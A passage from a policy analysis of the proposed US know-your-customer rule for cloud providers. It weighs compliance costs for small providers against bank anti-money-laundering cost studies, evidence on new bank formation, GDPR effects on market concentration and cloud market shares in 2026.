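Commenters used the comparison with banks selectively. Voci argued that the government should not compare KYC in finance with KYC for cloud companies, because banks have international agreements and common standards for verifying identity and cloud companies have neither. In the same letter, Voci cited banks' dedicated identity-verification teams as a sign of what cloud companies would have to spend. Cloud screening could in theory cost as much as bank screening and achieve less, but supporting that claim would require evidence that cloud companies would do comparable work.

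### The advisory committee's finding on effectiveness

The trade groups also argued that the spending would do little to improve security, citing a September 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC). As i2Coalition quotes it, the committee concluded that making providers verify foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce malicious foreign actors' abuse of American infrastructure. It also expected friction with allies. CCIA quotes its warning that the market for stolen identities would grow to meet attackers' demand. The committee wanted the government to develop a framework of best practices against abuse first and consider customer identification later.

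This finding is awkward for the Department, but it has two weaknesses. The committee assessed a requirement to collect national identification information, which the Department left out of its 2024 proposal. It also said that nobody had briefed it on rigorous studies of the trade-offs of distinguishing foreign abusers of cloud services from domestic ones. So its conclusion is an informed judgment, though the Department had no better evidence for the opposite view. Stolen identities would certainly defeat some checks, but attackers have to spend money and time to get them, and no one seems to have measured whether that would deter many attackers.

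### Who spoke for small providers

Hyperscalers submitted their own comments. Amazon Web Services told the Department that the rule could drive customers to foreign providers and divert resources from more effective work against malicious activity (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Microsoft wanted the Department to drop "burdensome and ineffective" data collection and keep what was most useful (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

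The largest providers opposed the proposal, even though heavy fixed costs may protect them from competition. A hyperscaler would probably gain an advantage over small American rivals, but it would also lose foreign customers to companies outside the rule, and it has many more foreign customers to lose than those rivals do. The filings don't show which effect would be larger.

No neocloud or small GPU cloud seems to have made a prominent case of its own, although the 522 comments could include one. Small firms mostly appear in filings by associations. Voci called identity programs "cost prohibitive" for small businesses and new entrants, but gave no figure. Voci added that small providers already struggle to afford tools against fraud and account theft, so a CIP might take money from their existing defenses.

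The filing closest to a small provider's view may be *Comments on “E.O. 13984/E.O. 14110* (2024), from The Digital Chamber, a blockchain trade association. It described decentralized infrastructure providers that are often small, lack the resources of ordinary cloud companies and may have no direct relationship with their users. It gave no costs either, and it argued that most blockchain products fall outside the definition of IaaS, so it provides little evidence about companies that rent out GPUs.

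The record therefore lacks evidence from the companies likely to bear the heaviest burden. A few small hosts and neoclouds could have reported how many foreign customers they have, how they sign them up and what a verification vendor would charge. That information would be more useful than another comparison with global banks.

### Limiting the duty to large users of computing power

Some supporters of KYC would apply it to very few customers, which would avoid most of these costs. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed full checks only for customers using enough computing power to train the most advanced AI models. They wrote before the Department published its proposal, but they anticipated the complaint about cost.

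Multiplying the chip hours on a customer's bill by the chip's speed gives the most operations the customer could have run. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a later comment to the Department, supported a threshold of 10^26 operations, with warnings at 50 and 80 percent of that total. A customer that passed the threshold without completing its checks would lose access.

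They calculated that a training run of that size would take about 48,000 rented Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days and cost at least $350 million. A neocloud with 1,000 such chips, all rented to one customer, would need almost eight years to reach the threshold. The robotics company that rented 64 GPUs for three months would reach about 0.2 percent of it. Faster chips have since made the threshold easier to reach, but a very small provider would still be unlikely to have a customer that reached it.

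The proposal therefore answers the objection that providers would have to check everyone. It also makes the cost of each check almost irrelevant. Egan and Heim would require more information than the Department would, including directors' names and the purpose of the computing, but even a check that took an employee a month, at about $19,000, would cost roughly 0.005 percent of a $350 million contract. A numerical threshold is also much clearer than "risk-based". Voci and BSA both suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations for the AI reporting duty. BSA would also have foreign customers report themselves, so the provider would only have to confirm that they had done so.

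The threshold helps resellers less, because an owner can measure how much computing power a reseller buys but not how many customers use it. Egan and Heim would have providers investigate those who sublease the capacity where relevant, which raises the dispute over customer lists again. They would also have providers check for a single customer posing as several. This requires some knowledge of customers below the threshold, although Egan and Heim think providers probably check for this already.

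A threshold for AI training also doesn't help against hackers, who can do great damage from a cheap server and are the reason for Executive Order 13984. Egan and Heim suggested light checks for all IaaS customers under that order and thorough checks for those above the threshold. They didn't say what the light checks would include or cost. Every small host would still need some kind of program, so much of the fixed cost that i2Coalition objected to would remain.

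## How compliance costs vary with the size of a bank

Banks have had to check their customers for decades, so researchers know much more about what this costs than about the cost of cloud screening. Small American banks spend about two to three times as large a share of their expenses on compliance as larger ones do. But most studies behind that comparison count the cost of following every banking rule, including consumer protection and capital requirements. In the one study that separates out customer checks, the cost of checking a new account has no clear link to the size of the bank. Small banks' disadvantage seems to come mainly from the rest of the program, such as audits and list searches.

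### The cost of all banking rules

The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016) uses survey data from 469 commercial banks with up to $10 billion in assets. It compares the amount each bank reported spending on compliance in 2014 with its noninterest expenses, meaning running costs such as salaries and legal fees. Banks with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of $163,800 on compliance, or 8.7 percent of noninterest expenses. Those with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets spent an average of $1.8 million, or 2.9 percent.

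The two averages imply noninterest expenses of about $1.9 million and $62 million. A straight line through them gives

C = $113,000 + 0.027 × E

where E is a bank's noninterest expenses. If costs really followed this line, every bank would pay about $113,000 a year whatever its size, plus 2.7 cents per dollar of noninterest expense. The fixed part would make up 69 percent of compliance costs at an average bank in the smallest group and 6 percent in the largest. But a line fits any two points, so this is only an illustration, and the $113,000 covers many more rules than a cloud provider would face.

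Staff accounted for more than 60 percent of compliance spending in every size group. The cost of compliance staff fell from 5.3 percent of noninterest expenses at the smallest banks to 1.8 percent at the largest, but legal costs took about the same share of noninterest expenses at every size. That is a little surprising, since a small bank's lawyer should need as long to read a rule as a large bank's. Perhaps large banks have more legal questions.

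The researchers found no sign that small banks spend more because they comply better. They checked the confidential ratings that supervisors give to bank management, and highly rated banks were, if anything, more common in the larger size groups.

The gap in compliance costs between small and large banks depends on the sample. A later St. Louis Fed report covered more than 1,000 banks from 2014 to 2016, and is summarized in *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report* by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which runs the survey. The report found that compliance took nearly 10 percent of noninterest expenses at banks with under $100 million in assets and just over 5 percent at those with $1 billion to $10 billion. The difference was about twofold, compared with threefold in the 2014 sample.

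In *Too Small to Scale*, Siems and Ross divided the banks in the CSBS surveys from 2015 to 2024 into four groups by assets and compared the share of each type of expense that went to compliance. The smallest quarter of banks spent 11 to 15.5 percent of payroll on compliance, depending on the year, and the largest quarter spent 6 to 10 percent. For data processing, the ranges were 16.5 to 22 percent and 10 to 14 percent. The widest gap was in consulting, where compliance took 50 to 64 percent of the smallest banks' spending and 19 to 30 percent of the largest banks'. A small bank may hire consultants mainly when a rule requires expertise it lacks, while a large one also pays for advice on the rest of its business. Compliance's share of legal costs again showed no consistent difference by bank size.

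The key findings in CSBS's *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026) contain no new cost figures. For the second year in a row, bankers named interest margins and deposit growth as their top external risks.

Small banks have higher overhead of every kind relative to their assets, so some of the gap has nothing to do with regulation. The Kansas City Fed reports that overhead is highest at the smallest banks, with a median of 2.68 percent of assets in 2025 for those with under $250 million in assets. The St. Louis Fed's measure largely accounts for this because it compares compliance spending with other overhead, and small banks still spend relatively more on compliance. Their disadvantage would be larger if compliance spending were measured against assets.

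*Quantifying the Costs of Additional Regulation on Community Banks*, by Feldman, Heinecke and Schmidt, simulates a new rule's effect on a bank's profits by assuming that the bank has to hire more staff. None of these studies observed the effect directly. For banks with less than $50 million in assets, according to the Minneapolis Fed, half an extra employee would lower median profitability by 0.14 percentage points and make another 6 percent of the banks unprofitable. Two extra employees would lower it by 0.45 points and make another 33 percent unprofitable. The Department of Commerce estimated 549 hours for a cloud provider, a little over a quarter of one employee. That is near the bottom of the simulated range, but a firm that can't find someone to work so few hours may have to hire for more.

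### The cost of customer checks alone

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, studied a narrower set of costs at 11 banks and credit unions. Its *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) covers what they spent directly in 2018 to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. GAO chose institutions of very different sizes and warned that the results don't represent banks in general. It also didn't assess how well the institutions' compliance programs worked.

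The total cost of anti-money-laundering work ranged from about $14,000 at a credit union with under $50 million in assets to about $21 million at a bank with over $50 billion. The burden was heavier for the smaller institutions, with costs averaging about 2 percent of operating expenses at the three smallest and 0.6 percent at the three largest. But these costs were far from purely fixed, since the most expensive program cost 1,500 times as much as the cheapest.

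Customer due diligence, which includes verifying identity, finding beneficial owners and judging risk, made up 29 percent of these costs on average and between 15 and 59 percent at individual institutions. GAO also estimated the staff cost of these checks per new account:

| Institution (assets) | New accounts in 2018 | Cost per new account |
|---|---|---|
| Very large bank A ($101 billion or more) | 100,001–500,000 | $44 |
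| Very large bank B ($51–100 billion) | over 500,000 | $6 |
| Large bank ($1.1–5 billion) | 501–1,000 | $10 |
| Large community bank A ($501–600 million) | 1,001–5,000 | $17 |
| Large community bank B ($401–500 million) | 1,001–5,000 | $5 |
| Large credit union A ($101–200 million) | 401–500 | $31 |
| Large credit union B ($101–200 million) | 501–1,000 | $6 |
| Small community bank A ($101–200 million) | 501–1,000 | $12 |
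| Small community bank B ($101–200 million) | 501–1,000 | $18 |
| Small credit union A ($50 million or less) | 200 or fewer | $7 |
| Small credit union B ($50 million or less) | 200 or fewer | $8 |

The average cost is $15, and the biggest bank paid the most. The type of customer seems to matter more than the size of the bank. Staff needed about 30 minutes to collect and review information for a personal account and over an hour for a business account, which often involved identifying owners. The table leaves out software, where a large bank's automation would appear.

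GAO's other figures suggest that due diligence on customers took roughly the same share of operating expenses, 0.3 to 0.4 percent, at one of the small credit unions and at the bank with the $21 million program. At the credit union, due diligence cost about $2,600, or 16 to 19 percent of total anti-money-laundering costs, which were about 2 percent of operating expenses. At the bank, it cost about $12 million. The bank's share assumes that its program took 0.6 percent of operating expenses, the average for the three largest banks. On that assumption, the rest of the program took about six times as large a share at the credit union as at the bank.

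Part of that remainder was list checking. FinCEN sends banks lists of people whom law enforcement is investigating, and banks must search their records for those names. It sent 28 lists in 2018. Small credit union B searched by hand, which took about eight hours per list, or 224 hours over the year, and accounted for about a third of its anti-money-laundering costs. The other ten institutions used software and mostly needed an hour or less per list.

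All but the two largest institutions also hired an outside auditor to test their programs, at an average cost of about $14,000. The two largest used their own audit teams, which cost $400,000 and $600,000 a year.

The smaller institutions spent an average of about $1,800 a year on updating their written procedures and assessing their risks, while the two largest spent about $200,000 and $500,000. Setup costs for the rule on beneficial owners, which took effect in May 2018, followed the same pattern. Small credit union B spent less than $100 preparing for the rule and opened one business account that year. Very large bank A spent $3.7 million, including training for about 4,000 employees, and opened more than 36,000 business accounts. Each spent roughly $100 or less per business account opened that year. However, both already had identification programs to build on, which a cloud provider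 would not have.

### Evidence that mid-sized firms pay the most

Across the whole economy, the smallest firms don't spend the largest share of their payroll on compliance. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then used the results to score each occupation. They applied these scores to government data on staff and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to estimate how much of each firm's payroll goes to regulatory work. On their narrowest definition, the average firm spent 1.34 percent of payroll on compliance.

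The share of payroll that firms spent on compliance rose with size up to about 500 employees and then fell. The share for mid-sized firms was 47 percent higher than for the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than for the largest, so the largest firms' share was about 25 percent higher than the smallest firms'. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the fall above 500 employees to fixed costs, because large firms can hand compliance to a few specialists. They attribute the rise below 500 largely to exemptions and lighter rules for small businesses, and found no sign that more lenient enforcement played a part.

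This seems to contradict the bank studies. Many of the banks in the St. Louis Fed's sample must have had fewer than 500 employees, yet the burden there fell as banks grew. The most likely explanation is that small firms in many industries escape much of the regulation, while even a tiny bank has to run a full anti-money-laundering program. Small banks get some relief. The Congressional Research Service's *An Analysis of the Regulatory Burden on Small Banks* notes that examiners visit some of them less often, and disputes that bank regulation is one-size-fits-all. But this relief has not been enough to offset their fixed costs.

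Like banking rules, the 2024 cloud proposal has no exemption for small providers, so they would face the fixed costs without the relief that keeps small firms' costs down elsewhere. If a final rule exempted firms below a certain size, the heaviest burden would probably fall on those just above that size.

The payroll study also doesn't fully capture some costs that matter to a small cloud provider. It doesn't separately measure the one-time cost of learning a rule and setting up a system, and it leaves out payments to outside lawyers and consultants. Trebbi and colleagues cite an industry survey in which outside advisers account for only 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance, but the share could be much higher at a firm with no compliance staff. Scoring jobs by occupation can also miss compliance work done by, for example, an office manager at a ten-person company who spends a day a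 week on it. As a partial check, Trebbi and colleagues compared 14 million job advertisements and found that mid-sized firms asked for more compliance skills than small or large firms did, even for the same occupation.

### Problems with self-reported costs

Banks don't track the compliance costs spread through their operations, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so anyone answering a survey has to estimate them. A loan officer who asks a borrower for ownership documents is doing both compliance and lending work, and bankers might classify that time differently. Siems and Ross acknowledge this problem in their own data.

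Even careful cost estimates depend on what they include. At one large bank, the anti-money-laundering department had a budget of about $13 million, including office space and depreciation on computers. GAO left out those overheads but added the time of tellers and branch managers, and got about $15 million.

CSBS also tells bankers that the survey is a chance to share their views with policymakers and that its results have featured in congressional hearings. The St. Louis Fed's researchers cautioned that their results would be biased if small banks exaggerated their burden or if the banks that responded were unusual.

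Exaggeration would inflate the gap between small and large banks only if small banks exaggerated more. If every bank overstated its costs by half, the true share at the smallest banks would still be three times the share at the largest. If only the smallest did so, their true share would be 5.8 percent instead of 8.7, still twice the 2.9 percent at the largest. The St. Louis Fed's finding that compliance takes a larger share at small banks is therefore fairly safe, but its estimate of the gap is less reliable.

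Summaries of survey data also need checking against the data itself. Siems and Ross conclude that compliance takes more than a fifth of what the smallest banks spend on staff and data processing, but their own figure for payroll never exceeds 15.5 percent.

GAO's method is less open to exaggeration because GAO estimated the cost of each task from staff time, software fees and payments to vendors. But the information came from the banks, and GAO studied only 11 institutions.

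### Changes to bank rules in 2025 and 2026

Executive Order 14192, of January 2025, set a policy of reducing what private firms spend on complying with federal rules. Banks had long objected to having to collect ownership information every time a company opened another account, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FinCEN Issues Exceptive Relief to Streamline Beneficial Ownership Requirements*. On February 13, 2026, FinCEN issued an order ending that requirement. A bank must still check a company's owners when the company opens its first account and when new facts cast doubt on the earlier information, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy.

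FinCEN's November 2026 proposal would make this relief permanent, but ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026) reports that it would also specify what information banks must collect about owners and stop accepting individual taxpayer identification numbers. Gayed (2026), in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, adds that banks could get owners' details from third parties if the person opening the account certifies them. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

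The regulators have not put a dollar figure on the savings. Gayed reports that FinCEN expects the rule to save money overall but considers the public data too limited to estimate how much. The FDIC (2026), which supervises many smaller banks, welcomed the proposal's aim of reducing unnecessary burden.

FinCEN estimated that institutions open about 5.46 million new business accounts a year, by multiplying 14,554 institutions by 1.5 accounts per working day and 250 working days. That total includes first accounts, which banks would still have to check. It also assumes that every institution opens 375 new business accounts a year, although GAO's sample ranged from one to more than 36,000, so it can't show how much of the saving would go to small banks.

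Large banks will probably get most of the savings from skipping repeat checks. Skipping them lowers the cost per customer and helps most where business customers open many accounts. A credit union that opens one business account a year saves almost nothing, and it still has to pay for its written program, training and audit.

An earlier proposal, from April 2026, might do more to help small banks with low-risk customers. The proposal (FinCEN, 2026) would let banks move resources from lower-risk to higher-risk areas, and would require federal banking regulators to consult FinCEN before taking certain actions over a bank's program. Every bank would still need written procedures, a risk assessment and independent testing, so most of the fixed work would remain.

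In 2026, FinCEN permanently exempted American businesses from disclosing their owners to the government, Sanneh (2026) reports in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*. Banks had hoped to use a database of those disclosures for their own ownership checks, which could have made the checks cheaper. Without it, each bank has to keep asking companies who owns them.

FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a joint proposal with the banking agencies, would extend identification duties to issuers of payment stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value. Many of these firms would be building a program from scratch, so they would be a closer comparison for cloud providers than banks are.

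### How far the comparison with cloud providers holds

Banks and cloud providers would do much of the same work to identify customers. Both would need a written CIP, and both would look for owners with at least 25 percent of a company. But a bank's anti-money-laundering program includes a good deal that the 2024 cloud proposal does not:

| Work at the bank | Average share of costs in GAO's sample | Closest cloud duty |
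|---|---|---|
| Customer due diligence | 29% | Checking identities and owners |
| Reports to the government, mainly on suspicious transactions | 28% | None for ordinary customers |
| Written controls, independent testing and training | 18% | Writing, updating and certifying the CIP |
| Software and general vendors | 17% | Verification software and secure storage |
| Other duties, including list searches and records of transfers | 9% | List checks |

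Even the 29 percent is too high for a cloud provider, because GAO's definition of due diligence includes monitoring customers' transactions. Monitoring takes a lot of work for few results. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine reports. A cloud provider would do similar work only if it had to monitor how customers used its machines, as Heim and colleagues proposed for certain customers.

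Figures for all bank compliance are therefore a poor guide to the cost of cloud screening. The St. Louis Fed's 8.7 percent for the smallest banks is more than 20 times the share that customer checks took at GAO's small credit union. GAO's 2 percent for the smallest institutions is a better starting point because it includes the fixed parts of the program as well as the checks. It may be too low for a cloud provider's first few years, since none of GAO's institutions was building a program from nothing.

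The Department of Commerce's estimate allowed 20 minutes per foreign customer, but bank staff in GAO's data needed over an hour for a business account. If a cloud provider opened 100 foreign business accounts a year and each took an hour at the Department's assumed wage of $118 an hour, its yearly cost in the low case would rise from $18,168 to about $26,000. That wage may be too high for this work, though, because GAO's average of $15 per account, for checks lasting at least half an hour, implies staff costs of no more than about $30 an hour.

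The Department seems to have overestimated the cost of updating the CIP. It allowed $4,872 a year in the low case and $39,624 in the high case, while the smaller banks GAO studied spent about $1,800 on procedures and risk assessments. Those banks were maintaining existing programs and had known the requirements for years. A cloud provider's costs would probably be closer to theirs once the rule was settled and it had a program to copy.

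Banks have supervision costs that the cloud estimate does not include. Federal agencies examine a bank's anti-money-laundering program every 12 to 18 months, and from 2015 to 2018 they cited about 23 percent of banks each year for violations, mostly technical ones. The cloud proposal relies mainly on yearly certification, and the Department's tables do not include the cost of an outside audit. The smaller banks that GAO studied paid an average of $14,000 for an audit, which would raise the low estimate for one cloud provider by about three quarters.

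Banks can also buy compliance software from an established market. One small credit union paid about $1,000 a year for software that verified new customers' identities, and a small community bank paid about $7,200 for software that flagged unusual transactions. Cloud providers could use some of the same identity tools, but a product built for a bank teller doesn't fit into a web form that gives a customer a GPU within minutes. The i2Coalition member that expected to spend more than $1 million seems to have been thinking of the cost of integrating identity checks into that kind of form.

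Banks and cloud providers also have different customers. People expect to show identification at a bank, often in person, and a local business can bring a certificate from a state agency. The cloud rule is aimed at foreign customers, who sign up online and may have documents that the provider's staff can't read. GAO's $15 average is almost certainly too low for a foreign company with several layers of owners, but the cost is still far below the $500 or more per review in the survey of global banks that i2Coalition cited.

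Small banks often limit their costs by avoiding expensive customers. Ten of GAO's 11 institutions, all except the largest, did so. At least six refused accounts to money services businesses, such as check cashers and money transmitters, because they were costly to monitor. Five did not offer online banking or online account opening, partly for the same reason. One small community bank decided against a branch near a college because of the cost of monitoring its many international students. Small cloud providers might likewise turn away foreign customers to avoid monitoring costs.

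## Whether compliance costs have concentrated other markets

Small banks pay proportionally more for compliance, but that alone doesn't show that compliance closes small banks or keeps new ones from opening. A small bank can accept lower profits, or charge a little more to customers who value a local lender. Even a fall in the number of small banks wouldn't prove that the largest banks had gained market power, the ability to charge more than competition would normally allow. If fifty small banks close and a dozen mid-sized ones take over their customers, competition may be as strong as before.

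Researchers have looked for these further effects in American banking, where almost no new banks opened after 2010, and in website technology after the European Union began enforcing its privacy law in 2018. Both markets are useful comparisons for cloud screening.

### New American banks after 2010

From 1976 to 2009, an average of more than 130 new banks opened in the US each year. From 2010 to 2015, only four opened in total, according to *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014). Some politicians blamed the rules that followed the financial crisis, but interest rates were also near zero and the economy was weak, both of which reduce bank profits.

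The number of banks fell after 2007 mostly because few new ones opened. *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry* (McCord and Prescott, 2014) found that the number fell by 14 percent from 2007 to 2013, although banks failed or were bought at about the same rate as before the crisis. *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession* (McCord, Prescott and Sablik, 2015) simulates what would have happened if new banks had kept opening at a more typical rate. The total falls by 269 in the simulation, compared with the actual 836, so the lack of new banks accounts for about two thirds of the decline. If compliance costs reduced the number of small banks in this period, they did so mostly by discouraging people from starting them.

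Adams and Gramlich tried to separate the effect of regulation on new bank openings from that of the economy. They used records for about 3,100 counties from 1976 to 2013 to estimate how the chance of a new bank opening depends on interest rates, local population, income and other conditions. Interest rates matter especially to new banks because, when rates fall, they have no older loans still earning higher rates. The model represents each major banking law with a variable that changes from 0 to 1 in the year of the law and stays at 1.

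With the 2010 switch off, the model predicts 136 new banks in the conditions of 2006 and 34 in those of 2013. The economy and interest rates alone would therefore have caused 75 percent of the decline. With the switch on and the healthy conditions of 2006, the model predicts 9 new banks, a decline of 94 percent. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because a would-be founder can have more than one sufficient reason to stay out. The weak economy deters about three quarters of founders, and whatever changed in 2010 deters about 94 percent of the rest.

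However, the 2010 switch captures every lasting change that began around that year, including new attitudes to risk and any special effect of near-zero interest rates. Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation alone could explain anywhere from none of the decline to nearly all of it. They also found that existing banks were expanding into new areas much less than before, which rules aimed only at new banks would not explain.

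Another switch in the model is more relevant to customer screening. It turns on in 2001, when Congress tightened the anti-money-laundering rules. Fewer banks opened afterward than the model would otherwise predict, though the effect is about a fifth as large as that of the 2010 switch. It may reflect the cost of checking customers, but it would also include the effect of any other lasting change that began in 2001.

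McCord and colleagues doubted that low interest rates could be the main cause. Banks' net interest income was similar in the recovery from the 2001 recession, and lower after the 1981–82 recession, yet many more banks opened in both periods. Their proposed test was whether new banks would return once the economy improved and the Federal Reserve raised rates, as would be expected if low rates and a weak economy were to blame.

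The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5 percent by July 2023, and small banks' income rose markedly. Yet only nine new banks opened in 2023. *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) reports an average of fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024. Low interest rates therefore can't fully explain why so few banks have opened, although this doesn't establish that regulation explains the rest.

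Jones and colleagues mainly blame technology. Online banking lets a large bank serve a town without opening a branch there, so fewer places need a new bank. Their model, based on yearly national figures from 1960 to 2023, predicts 182 new banks in an average year. A typical increase (one standard deviation) in business spending on information technology lowers that prediction by 88. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of pages in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, lowers it by 34. The same size of increase in the capital that new banks start with lowers it by 57.

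The two regulatory effects total about 80, nearly as much as the technology effect. But technology spending has moved far from its long-run average and won't return to it, whereas the government could relax the rules. Under 2023 conditions, relaxing both would add about 13 banks to a predicted 16. (The article's conclusion gives five or six, but its separate estimates imply 13.) That would be a large percentage increase, but the total would still be far below the old numbers.

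This evidence for technology is weaker than the model's good fit suggests. Spending on technology has risen over the whole period, so its estimated effect could include the effects of anything else that gradually made banking harder for newcomers. Federal Register pages are also a crude measure of banking regulation because they cover every industry. When Jones and colleagues measured technology by internet use instead, it appeared to help new banks, and the estimated harm from regulation grew.

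None of the studies found an obvious increase in banks' overhead relative to assets in the years after the crisis, though a sharp rise in compliance costs might have caused one. McCord and colleagues point out that other savings could have hidden such a rise. They cite a survey in which the median small bank's compliance staff grew from one person to two within three years of the 2010 reforms. Overhead figures also cover only banks that opened, so they don't show what discouraged the founders who gave up.

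Regulation may have helped keep new banks out, but the studies don't measure its effect. They also don't test whether the largest banks used the lack of newcomers to raise prices.

### Website technology after Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began enforcing on May 25, 2018, restricts what companies may do with personal data. It affected how websites dealt with their vendors, the outside companies that supply services such as advertising, visitor statistics and video. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) examines which vendors the websites dropped.

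Researchers scanned the home pages of more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a service that made them appear to be in France. Software recorded each vendor that a page contacted. The average site used 14.5 vendors just before GDPR enforcement began and 12.4 a week later, a drop of about 15 percent. Three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline.

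To measure concentration, they used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. Four firms with 25 percent each give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The index for all vendors rose from 146 to 171 in the first week, or 17 percent. The original figure was very low because websites use many vendors for many purposes, so the results for separate types of service are more informative:

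| Type of vendor | Change in vendors per site, first week | Change in HHI, first week | Change in HHI by end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | −24.1% | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Google and Facebook account for the overall rise in concentration. Without them, it fell by 6 percent. Both companies lost customers but gained market share because smaller vendors lost more. The proportion of sites using Facebook, for example, fell from 49.8 to 45.0 percent.

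By the end of 2018, both vendor use and overall concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels, but advertising, which regulators had criticized most, remained more concentrated. This reversal is hard to interpret because websites had been adding vendors for years before the law, and regulators issued no fines in this industry until December 2020. Websites may have found affordable ways to comply, or decided that they would not be punished. The study also has only one scan from before the deadline and no comparison group of websites that were clearly unaffected by the law, so its first-week results are more reliable than its later ones.

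*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose, with most vendors losing market share.

Johnson and colleagues give two likely reasons why websites kept large vendors. A large vendor might offer a better product, or it might comply better with the law and so expose the website to less legal risk. Product quality seems to have mattered a great deal in advertising. When a site that used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's dropped one, it kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. Sites did this even though Google was more trouble to use, because it had not joined the industry's standard system for passing on users' consent. A website that depends on advertising revenue may have been unable to give up Google's service.

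Before the law took effect, some economists expected large firms to benefit because users would more readily consent to firms they knew. Johnson and colleagues found little sign of this. Concentration rose by 25 points both on sites with tools for managing consent and on sites without them, so websites' choices seem to have mattered more than visitors' choices.

The study measured which vendors websites used. It has no data on prices or on vendors going out of business, so it shows that market shares changed, but not whether any vendor had market power or left the market.

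### How the same effects could reach cloud companies

Fixed costs are the most obvious way compliance could concentrate a market. Every provider has to write and maintain a compliance program, and a founder who doubts that the business will earn enough to cover it may never start. The bank studies are consistent with this, but the GDPR study found that vendors lost market share because their customers dropped them, regardless of what the vendors themselves spent on compliance.

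That is less likely to happen in the cloud. A website could be fined for sharing data with a careless vendor, but a company that rents GPUs would not be liable if its provider failed to check other customers. The company would still have a practical reason to stay with a large provider. A foreign company that has already explained its ownership to a hyperscaler would have to do so again to try a small neocloud, which could no longer promise it a GPU within minutes. The hyperscaler's new customers would face the same delay, but it has many more existing customers.

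Legal risk can also reach small firms through contracts. Google brought several advertising vendors under its own GDPR compliance terms. A hyperscaler that had to answer for its foreign resellers might likewise require them to follow its procedures and accept audits. It might also prefer a few large resellers to many small ones. Under the November 2026 export rule, chip suppliers need to know where their chips are going, so they too may find established buyers easier to approve.

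The size of the penalty could affect which customers a small provider serves. GDPR fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, even if few of its users are European. Websites with a small European audience cut about twice as many vendors as those with a mostly European one, and Johnson and colleagues suspect the design of the fines is why. Suppose a host earns $250,000 of its $5 million revenue, or 5 percent, from foreign customers. One penalty under the 2024 proposal could equal a year of that foreign revenue. The host could sensibly stop accepting foreign customers and stay in business, and some of those customers would move to larger providers.

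An exemption for small firms would avoid these problems but could discourage growth. Suppose that firms with less than $5 million in revenue were exempt, and that screening cost $61,724 a year, the earlier high-hours estimate for a small firm. A firm that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit would have to grow about $309,000, or 6 percent, past the limit to recover that cost. A neocloud that triples its revenue every year would grow that much in about three weeks. A host growing by 3 percent a year would need two years, and might prefer to stay small or split itself into two companies. This would be a problem only if the Department added such an exemption to its proposal.

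### Cloud market shares in 2026

The cloud market was already concentrated without a general US duty to screen customers. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to Synergy Research Group figures in Haranas (2026), *Cloud Market Share Q3*. A year earlier they had 29, 20 and 13 percent.

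The three providers' combined share has hardly changed. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives 61, 62 and 63 percent for the third quarters of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the 2026 figures again add up to 61. But their shares have become more equal, and the sum of the squared shares, which makes up most of the HHI for this market, fell from 1,410 to 1,293 in a year.

Newcomers have grown quickly. Neoclouds' combined revenue passed $5 billion in the second quarter of 2025, about triple the level of a year earlier, according to FastForward's *Microsoft, Google chip away at Amazon’s cloud dominance as neoclouds rise*. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports that CoreWeave's quarterly revenue grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in two years. By the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave and Anthropic each had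 2 percent of the market and SpaceX had 3 percent.

These newcomers show that a firm able to raise billions of dollars can enter the market against the hyperscalers. A compliance program costing $100,000 a year, or even $1 million, would not have stopped any of them. Their success does not show what would happen to small firms, which are too small to have much effect on the market figures. The market was worth $168 billion in the quarter, so a host with $5 million in annual revenue has about 0.0007 percent of it. If a thousand such hosts closed, less than one percentage point of the market would shift to other companies.

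Haranas reports that Synergy's chief analyst expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge or be bought. If a screening rule took effect during such a shakeout, separating the rule's effect from the market's would be as hard as it was for banks after 2010.

### Chips, capital and power

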